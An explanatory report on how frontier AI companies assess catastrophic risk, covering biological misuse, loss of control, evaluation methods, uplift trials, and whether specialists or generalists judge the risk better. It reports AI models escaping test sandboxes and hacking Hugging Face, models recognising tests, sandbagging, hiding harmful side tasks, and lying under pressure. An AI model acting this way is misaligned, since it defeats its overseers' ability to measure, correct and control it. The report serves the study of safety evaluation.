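# Diversity of expertise and viewpoint in AI companies' risk assessment

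## How AI companies assess catastrophic risk, and who takes part

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, try to work out whether a new model could contribute to a disaster. In a risk assessment, a company judges how likely and how severe the harm from a model is, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first formal policy for this work in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the testing organisation METR, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, among others.

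The policies differ on how large a harm must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on how the company meets its legal duties, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore meet only the later document's threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers instead to threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

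Most of the catastrophic harms that AI companies assess have never happened, so the companies cannot estimate risk from past cases the way an insurer does with house fires. They have test results, expert opinion and chains of argument. Competent people interpret these differently, so it matters who does the assessment.

### Biological misuse and loss of control

Two dangers show how varied the knowledge behind an assessment has to be.

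Biological misuse means using a model to help make or spread a harmful biological agent. For example, a terrorist with some scientific training might get stuck in the laboratory, ask a model what is going wrong, and receive an answer that puts the attempt back on track. Assessors call the difference a model makes "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. As the baseline for this comparison, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for new kinds of weapon, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model can look more dangerous against the older baseline.

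Loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small case from the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counts the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

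In biological misuse, a person uses the model to cause harm deliberately, whereas loss of control results from the model's own conduct and can occur even if every user means well. A virologist can say a lot about whether a novice could produce a pathogen but rather little about whether a model will escape a test environment.

### One model from testing to release

OpenAI's model Astra is a convenient example because the company made its judgement public at more than one stage. Astra caused concern because of its skill at hacking, not biology, but OpenAI uses the same procedure to assess biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). The procedure dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising it.

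Risk assessment begins with a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to a harm, including who or what would cause it and the steps required. Subject specialists draw up these threat models, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves them. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it passes five tests. The causal path to the harm must be plausible, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irremediable. The measurement requirement affects which risks OpenAI tracks. In 2025 it moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which is central to loss of control, to a list for further research because it thought the threat model was too immature. The company has since set out risk levels for loss of control in its *Frontier Governance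 Framework*, though it calls most of them exploratory.

OpenAI makes different people responsible for different catastrophic risks, according to both the Financial Times and the company. The newspaper reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed these risks, and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to one head of safety.

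For each threat model, companies decide in advance on a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they say they need stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic draws a similar line between known and novel weapons. It has another threshold for misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions. This threshold applies once people rely heavily on AI that has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Companies write these thresholds in words, so somebody has to decide whether a given test score amounts to "meaningful" help.

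Test engineers then measure what the model can do. At OpenAI, they test a version that seldom refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. They run automated tests first, and domain experts write the biological ones. If the results are unclear, the advisory group can ask for laboratory studies, consultations with specialists, or tests by outside organisations, which are slower and more expensive.

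After Astra's first results, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

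The advisory group reads a Capabilities Report to compare results with the threshold, then concludes that the model has crossed it, has not crossed it, or needs more study. Scores alone do not settle this. OpenAI points out that failing some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a model that passes them may still lack it. The company has therefore sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. This approach accepts false alarms to avoid missing a real danger, and someone more worried about withholding a useful model might choose differently. In Astra's case, further tests removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the 1 September conclusion that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

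Staff then list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and gather evidence that the safeguards work. The advisory group judges how much risk remains. OpenAI made it harder to get Astra to comply with harmful hacking requests and set up monitoring for signs that the model had broken through its limits. Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, acknowledged to reporters that the measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, according to Business Standard. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

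A safeguard also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a gap the company disclosed in August 2026. Knowledge of the company's own systems, rather than of viruses, helps people find a gap like this.

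Anthropic's staff also have to write their argument down, in a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. In-house subject experts draft the text, colleagues look for weak points, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The company had tried out the format a year earlier in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, where Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Two other employees and an outside organization, METR, reviewed that report.

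The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. One limitation is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, may be more common than the company believes. The chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment. It rates the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Terms like "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" reflect the judgement of particular people, and a different group with the same evidence might have chosen other words.

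Executives then make the decision. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final choice, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to a limited group of users first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board. Executives can also act when no threshold requires it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

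Companies no longer make these judgements only at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for research and internal use as well as public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. A review timed for release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because the models escaped during testing.

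### Four things that "diversity" can mean

OpenAI says that its advisory group provides "a diversity of perspectives". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro quotes OpenAI as hoping for an assessment field with "diverse expertise and approaches". These phrases can refer to at least four different things.

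Subject expertise is trained knowledge of a field that a threat model depends on, such as virology or the testing of AI systems. Viewpoint diversity means that assessors differ in their starting assumptions, their standards of proof or the weight they give to each kind of mistake. For example, one assessor might call a model dangerous only after seeing novices succeed in a laboratory, while a colleague with identical training might do so if nobody can rule the danger out.

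Independence means that an assessor has no financial, career or personal reason to reach the conclusion the company wants. Representation means that the people a model could harm or benefit, or someone who speaks for them, have a say in which risks the company looks at and how much risk it accepts.

Suppose a company asks five virologists it employs whether a new model gives dangerous uplift. The panel has subject expertise, at least for this question, because its members know which laboratory tasks beginners fail at and can tell sound advice from plausible nonsense.

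If all five panel members trained in similar laboratories and believe that practical skill never comes from reading, they will all rate the risk as low, and their agreement will look like five pieces of evidence when it is closer to one. This is correlated error, a mistake that several assessors share because they have the same training, data or assumptions. The panel members are also paid by a company that wants to release the model. They may be honest despite this, but an outsider cannot easily tell. Nobody on the panel represents, for example, the residents of a country whose hospitals could not cope with an outbreak, or the vaccine researchers who lose a useful tool if the safeguards are too strict.

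The differences are clearer when only one member of the panel changes at a time. Replacing one virologist with a university colleague who has the same training and no ties to the company adds some independence but perhaps no new viewpoint. Replacing her with a company virologist who thinks beginners can learn far more from a good text than her colleagues suppose adds a viewpoint without making the panel more independent. An engineer who knows how models behave under test would bring a different kind of expertise, which the panel needs if the model might be hiding what it can do. A health official from the country with the weak hospitals might change the decision without changing the estimate of uplift, because she would weigh the harm of a mistake differently.

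Complaints about specific companies fall into the same categories. When Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", they are asking for independence, and hiring more virologists would not address that. Worries about splitting OpenAI's preparedness team are about whether experts in separate fields still share what they know.

It can also be hard to find reviewers who are both expert and independent. The people who best understand tests for dangerous abilities often work for AI developers or depend on them for income, while someone outside the industry may have no such ties but miss what matters. Anthropic sensibly lists expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest as separate requirements for its outside reviewers, since a person can meet one without the other.

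The useful question is which of expertise, viewpoint, independence and representation improve a risk judgement, and under what conditions. The first three improve a judgement if they bring it closer to the truth, which is hard to check when the harm has never occurred. Representation may help earlier, by changing which harms the company looks for.

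## Subject expertise: what biological misuse and loss of control each require

Few people would dispute that a virologist should help judge whether a model could assist in making a virus. It is less clear who else a company needs for that judgement, or who has the equivalent expertise for loss of control. The answers depend largely on what the assessors have to show.

### What Anthropic's thresholds ask assessors to show

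Anthropic pairs each capability threshold with an argument that a developer should be able to make about a model that has crossed it. These definitions took effect in July 2026.

| Threshold | When an AI system crosses it | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the company's products or steal the model |
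| Novel chemical and biological weapons | It can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons, where those weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Attackers, including well-funded ones, do not become significantly more likely to cause harm on that scale |
| Misaligned systems | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act alone and covertly to a moderate degree, so that serious sabotage is plausible | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |

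Anthropic recommends these arguments to the whole industry and does not promise to satisfy all of them regardless of what its competitors do.

The threshold for known weapons depends on what a science graduate lacks. Someone who teaches laboratory beginners may know more about that than an eminent researcher who hasn't supervised a beginner for years. The argument also has to cover safeguards. Anthropic expects a strong case that users cannot easily get around a model's restrictions, and a company needs people skilled at bypassing them to make that case.

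For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if such a team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Assessors therefore need to know what these specialists contribute that a bright new PhD cannot, and the specialists themselves know this best. The definition is still changing, and Anthropic (2026) revised it in May to follow the threat model more closely.

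Whether a model meets the threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how much the company's staff rely on it and which systems it can reach. A test can measure the model's capacity for subterfuge, but not these facts about the workplace. Anthropic expects its safety argument to rest at first on what the model cannot do. As models improve, the company would need evidence about its monitoring, its limits on access and the model's tendency to deceive.

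### Evidence on biological misuse

The most common evidence comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures knowledge of how to fix practical problems in a virology laboratory. Dozens of virologists supplied the questions, many of which include images, and tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model.

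That score is hard to interpret. In its mid-2025 analysis, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI agrees with OpenAI that a low score is reassuring but a high one is inconclusive, because tests leave out so much of the real work. Epoch AI still considers the virology test more informative than the alternatives. One alternative tests whether the model can find errors planted in published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Another resembles a science quiz. Seeing why these tests are weaker requires some familiarity with laboratory work.

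It also takes familiarity with testing. SecureBio's 61% figure excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it reflects what the model knows rather than how much help an ordinary user would get.

Writing good test questions requires scientists with different expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of laboratory troubleshooting, protein function prediction and knowledge of biological risk, and few people could write questions for all of them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. Because the results were not public, the answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

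Experts can also question a model directly and follow up on what they find. SecureBio's virologists do this by hand, but specialist knowledge also matters when interpreting automated results. One SecureBio test measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. A tester without biosecurity training might have marked that as safe. SecureBio judged that the help could still be applied to a harmful case, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

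Anthropic used expert teams for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from the model's system card, the company's description of its tests. In an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders have yet to score any report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its minor variations were. A non-specialist could easily mistake either flaw for expertise. The blogger agrees that the model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher result would have crossed it.

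Uplift trials recruit the kind of people the threat model is about. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial by a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had AI models and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which shows a clear effect of uncertain size. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

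The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The novices evidently left some of the models' ability unused, and more practised users might have done better. A biologist can mark the answers in a trial like this, but someone who studies how people use AI is more likely to ask whether the participants used it well.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials closer to an attack, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People who could use Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures.

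Epoch AI found a problem with the threshold Anthropic had set for this trial. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as significant additional risk and gave the internet-only group's performance as 25%, so reaching the threshold would seem to require a score of 125%. That is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had not specified its range. A reader who is used to checking how measures work could notice this without knowing any biology.

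A written plan also leaves out manual skill. Laboratory workers rely on tacit knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how a reaction looks when it is ready. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift from AI. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many suppose. But the tasks were basic and the group was tiny. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger randomised trial of novices in a laboratory.

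Biologists disagree about how much the need for manual skill protects the public. Epoch AI notes that virologists seem to consider this need important, but not clearly more important than other obstacles, such as getting access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. A trial that gives participants a working laboratory removes that obstacle, which an experienced laboratory manager would probably notice sooner than a theorist.

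To judge whether anyone would attempt an attack, and how, a company also needs people who study terrorism and past weapons programmes. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. Virologists have no special insight into why they failed, but the reason affects how much a capable model might have helped. It might have made a difference if the cult mainly lacked technical advice, but it might have mattered much less if the trouble was haste, secrecy or poor management.

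Anthropic points out that terrorist groups were quick to adopt encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media, and it expects them to do the same with AI. It acknowledges that governments know more than companies about attackers' plans and intentions, and says it has learned a great deal from working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Governments presumably keep much of this knowledge secret, so a company may receive their conclusions without the evidence behind them.

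### Evidence on loss of control

For loss of control, assessors study the model's own conduct, and the relevant specialists are mostly people who build, test or attack software.

Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do without human help, and some of them overlap with biology. Turner describes one in which Sequitur Research, an outside group, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The result matters for biological misuse and also shows how well the model sustains a long piece of work. Engineers who build autonomous AI systems are the right people to judge whether the model had suitable tools and enough time, because a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak.

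Other tests measure how well a model can act covertly. In SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic uses, evaluators give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it is supposed to hide. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that earlier Claude models tended to reveal the side task in their written reasoning, and that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was much better at avoiding this.

Designing tests of deception is closer to experimental psychology than to computer security, because the tests have to separate a lie from a mistake. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, uses a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie (xAI, 2025). A model that is wrong both times may just be ignorant, but one that changes a correct answer under pressure is being dishonest.

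Evaluators can also test a model on tasks where breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Security engineers have to build the sandbox and decide what counts as an escape.

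The improvement looks large, but the same model and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior outside the tests harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research into the model's internals.

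Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an example from September 2025. About 13% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 openly showed that it recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone, and few people outside AI companies and specialised research groups have the training to do this work.

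Finally, assessors need to know how the company itself uses the model. In its August risk report, Anthropic assesses its own use of its models separately from its customers' use, which it considers less likely to lead to catastrophe. To check that judgement, an assessor has to understand the company's code reviews, monitoring and controls on what a model can access. An outside expert on AI deception might know little about any of these.

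### Certifying expertise when the harm has no precedent

A company can check a virologist's degree, publications and laboratory record, and can give her the Virology Capabilities Test. These checks show that she understands viruses, though they don't prove that she can forecast an AI-assisted attack. Viruses have caused real outbreaks, and experiments can show when she is wrong about them.

Expertise in biological misuse differs from expertise in loss of control only in degree. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were also "nascent and often speculative". A specialist in loss of control can have a solid record in computer security or interpretability, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes correctly. People also disagree about what "loss of control" covers. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a taxonomy that runs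 from events significant for US homeland security to human extinction, and describes its categories as approximate. Someone qualified to assess events at one end of that range may have little to contribute at the other.

Company policies reflect this imbalance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. For measures to give assurance against loss of control, the median was 6%. The scores cover only what companies had written down, so a company with good unpublished practices could have scored badly.

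The contrast was sharpest at xAI. Its August 2025 framework divided the path to a biological or chemical weapon into five critical steps at which its models should withhold help. The company identified the steps with experts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND, the engineering biology consortium EBRC, and SecureBio. Stelling and colleagues called this the leading practice in the industry, though they wanted outsiders to formally validate the result. xAI offered no comparable steps for loss of control, and described exact scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

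In that framework, xAI built a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio and required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. For loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. The two limits are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Still, a model that lied under pressure 40% of the time would have met the MASK limit, and xAI gave no scenario to explain why that would be acceptable.

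xAI (2025) kept the sentence about speculative scenarios in a December revision, and xAI (2026) repeated it in the framework that took effect on 30 June. The newer document does go further in other respects. It says that xAI has developed scenarios for its most significant risks, and it describes testing models as agents in controlled sandboxes. It no longer credits the four organisations that helped with the biological steps.

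xAI has an argument for its approach. Many stories about an AI escaping human control assume that it can hack, and the company already measures hacking ability because criminals could use it. That covers part of the problem, but a measure of what a model can do leaves open whether it would do it unprompted. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company has to model these scenarios if it wants to manage the risk adequately. The Hugging Face breach now gives assessors at least one real sequence of events to start from.

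Other companies have been reluctant too. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and set no criteria for acceptable risk for them, and that Cohere left out autonomous AI because it considered the research immature. By contrast, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists loss of control beside chemical, biological and cyber risks, and the company works with subject experts to develop threat scenarios for all of them. Immature research is a reason for low confidence in any scenario, but a company can still write one down so that others can criticise it.

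Companies have to describe the expertise they want because there is no established profession to draw on. Anthropic asks that its outside reviewers have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and says knowing how such tests can mislead is particularly important. This is a sensible substitute for requiring a degree, but someone at Anthropic still has to judge whether a reviewer's experience is the right kind.

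### When a low score has two explanations

If a new model does badly on a virology test, a biologist will probably conclude that it does not know enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's view that low scores are reassuring supports that conclusion. An alignment researcher, who studies whether AI systems act as their developers intend, will want to know whether the model was sandbagging, meaning that it recognised the test and deliberately did badly, because the score alone cannot rule this out.

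Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person instructed it to or without instruction. An uninstructed model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

A model could also produce a misleading score without any such strategy. Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well once it had recognised a test, and Anthropic suspected that recognising the test simply made the model's ethical principles more prominent. This would make the model look safer than it is on a test of honesty, but on a virology test it might lead the model to withhold a hazardous answer and so look less knowledgeable than it is.

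The biologist and the alignment researcher can make progress by examining the evidence together. They can first count refusals, since a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The biologist can then read the wrong answers. If the model fails easy questions but correctly answers harder ones that depend on the same knowledge, ignorance is a poor explanation. The alignment researcher would struggle to notice this pattern because he cannot tell a natural mistake in virology from a strange one.

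An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. thezvi thinks this relies too much on a model announcing its intentions. Anthropic argues that a model that sandbags might not reveal it in its reasoning every time, but probably would at least sometimes. That seems reasonable if the model sandbags habitually across many transcripts, but less so if it does so rarely and deliberately.

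Interpretability researchers could also suppress the internal patterns linked to test recognition, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and then rerun the virology questions. If the score rose sharply, the biologist would have to withdraw her conclusion. If the score stayed the same, she would have better grounds for her conclusion, though the researchers might have missed some of the relevant patterns.

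The leading models now score far above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so for them this example is mostly hypothetical. The problem is more pressing for novel weapons, where poor results are still treated as reassuring. Mythos 5.2's expert teams received low marks for feasibility, and the graders' comments suggest a real limit in the model's ability, since earlier models had shown similar failures of judgement. But the model also often suspects it is being tested, so Anthropic would have a stronger case if alignment researchers had examined the teams' sessions for signs that it withheld help.

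### Separate teams or mixed ones

One objection to organising risk assessment by subject is that specialists in separate teams will miss links like this. The biology team might report a low score and the alignment team might report that the model often recognises tests, but nobody considers the two findings together. The same could happen in outside review, because Anthropic allows itself to divide a Risk Report among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section.

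Mixed teams may lack depth. A group with one virologist, one security engineer and one interpretability researcher might notice that a low score is suspicious but be unable to explain it. It would also have nobody to catch the virologist's mistakes. The Virology Capabilities Test needed dozens of contributors because no single virologist knows the whole field.

Separate teams can handle the low-score problem as long as the biologists know that a low score raises a question outside their field, and the alignment researchers see the transcripts before the company treats the score as evidence of safety. A company can write that step into its procedure, but a procedure only covers links that somebody has already thought of, and companies do little to look for others. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies 10% or less for their commitments to identify unfamiliar risks. Specialist teams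 that meet regularly to question each other's results would be more likely to find links missing from the procedure.

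## Do specialists judge the risk better than generalists?

Besides writing and marking tests, virologists help companies judge how likely a beginner with a model is to succeed, and how much that adds to the chance of a disaster. The people who know the work best seem likely to be the best at estimating the risk. Researchers had an unusual chance to check this in 2025, because they collected forecasts from virologists and generalists before publishing the result of a large laboratory trial.

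Judging the risk involves three skills, and a person can have one without the others. The first is knowing how to carry out a laboratory task, as a virologist does. The second is predicting how novices will cope with that task, which requires knowing where beginners get stuck and how often they recover. The third is estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe, which depends on much that happens outside the laboratory, including who would want to cause one and what would hinder them.

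### What novices managed in eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks modelled the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a relatively safe virus that cannot replicate by itself. A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their usual safety filters.

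Participants received safety training, a goal for each task and use of a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out which procedure to follow and which materials to request, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759). With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result, as Active Site points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

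The group with models did, however, have a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in keeping human cells alive over several generations, which 69% managed with models and 55% without. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Models may therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or doubled them, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

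Anyone predicting bench results from written tests would have greatly overestimated the effect of using models. In the computer-based trial that Zhang reports, novices with models scored about 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet and an average of 22% for expert virologists.

Active Site's planners were wrong too. After consulting experts and running pilots, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The planners also expected cell culture to be hard, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

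### Who came closest

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Each person predicted what share of each group in the wet lab study would complete the three core tasks.

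| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions that the trial had answered. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. It included no virologists, although about three would have been proportionate.

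These groups are small, and the gaps between them could be partly luck. Virologists gave a median forecast of 40% for the group with models, against 20% for everyone else (p = 0.065). Superforecasters gave 16%, against 40% for all the specialists together (p = 0.239). Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how much the results depended on who took part, and superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest more than 75% of the time. The ordering is probably real, but it comes from a single trial, and the researchers decline to draw a firm conclusion about forecasting skill and subject expertise.

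The last column of the table suggests that the virologists' big mistake was to overestimate how many people would succeed with only a search engine, which they put at nearly a third. They expected models to add 10 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8 that superforecasters expected. In proportion, the virologists' medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial's pooled estimate, a ratio of 1.4, is closer to the virologists' view. This comparison is rough, because the median forecasts for the two trial groups may come from different people.

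One plausible explanation is that experts forget how hard they once found their work. Another is that the beginners they know are students who can ask a supervisor for help, whereas Active Site's participants had nobody to ask. A survey that compared virologists who regularly teach novices with those who do not could help distinguish these explanations.

### What the virologists' knowledge was good for

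Knowing how to do the work mattered a great deal in explaining the trial's result. Many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill protects the public, because the models contained so much relevant information yet helped so little. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND tested that interpretation by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

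The reanalysts looked at one core task's planning step, which participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the obstacle seemed to be hands-on skill. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. By the reanalysts' count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

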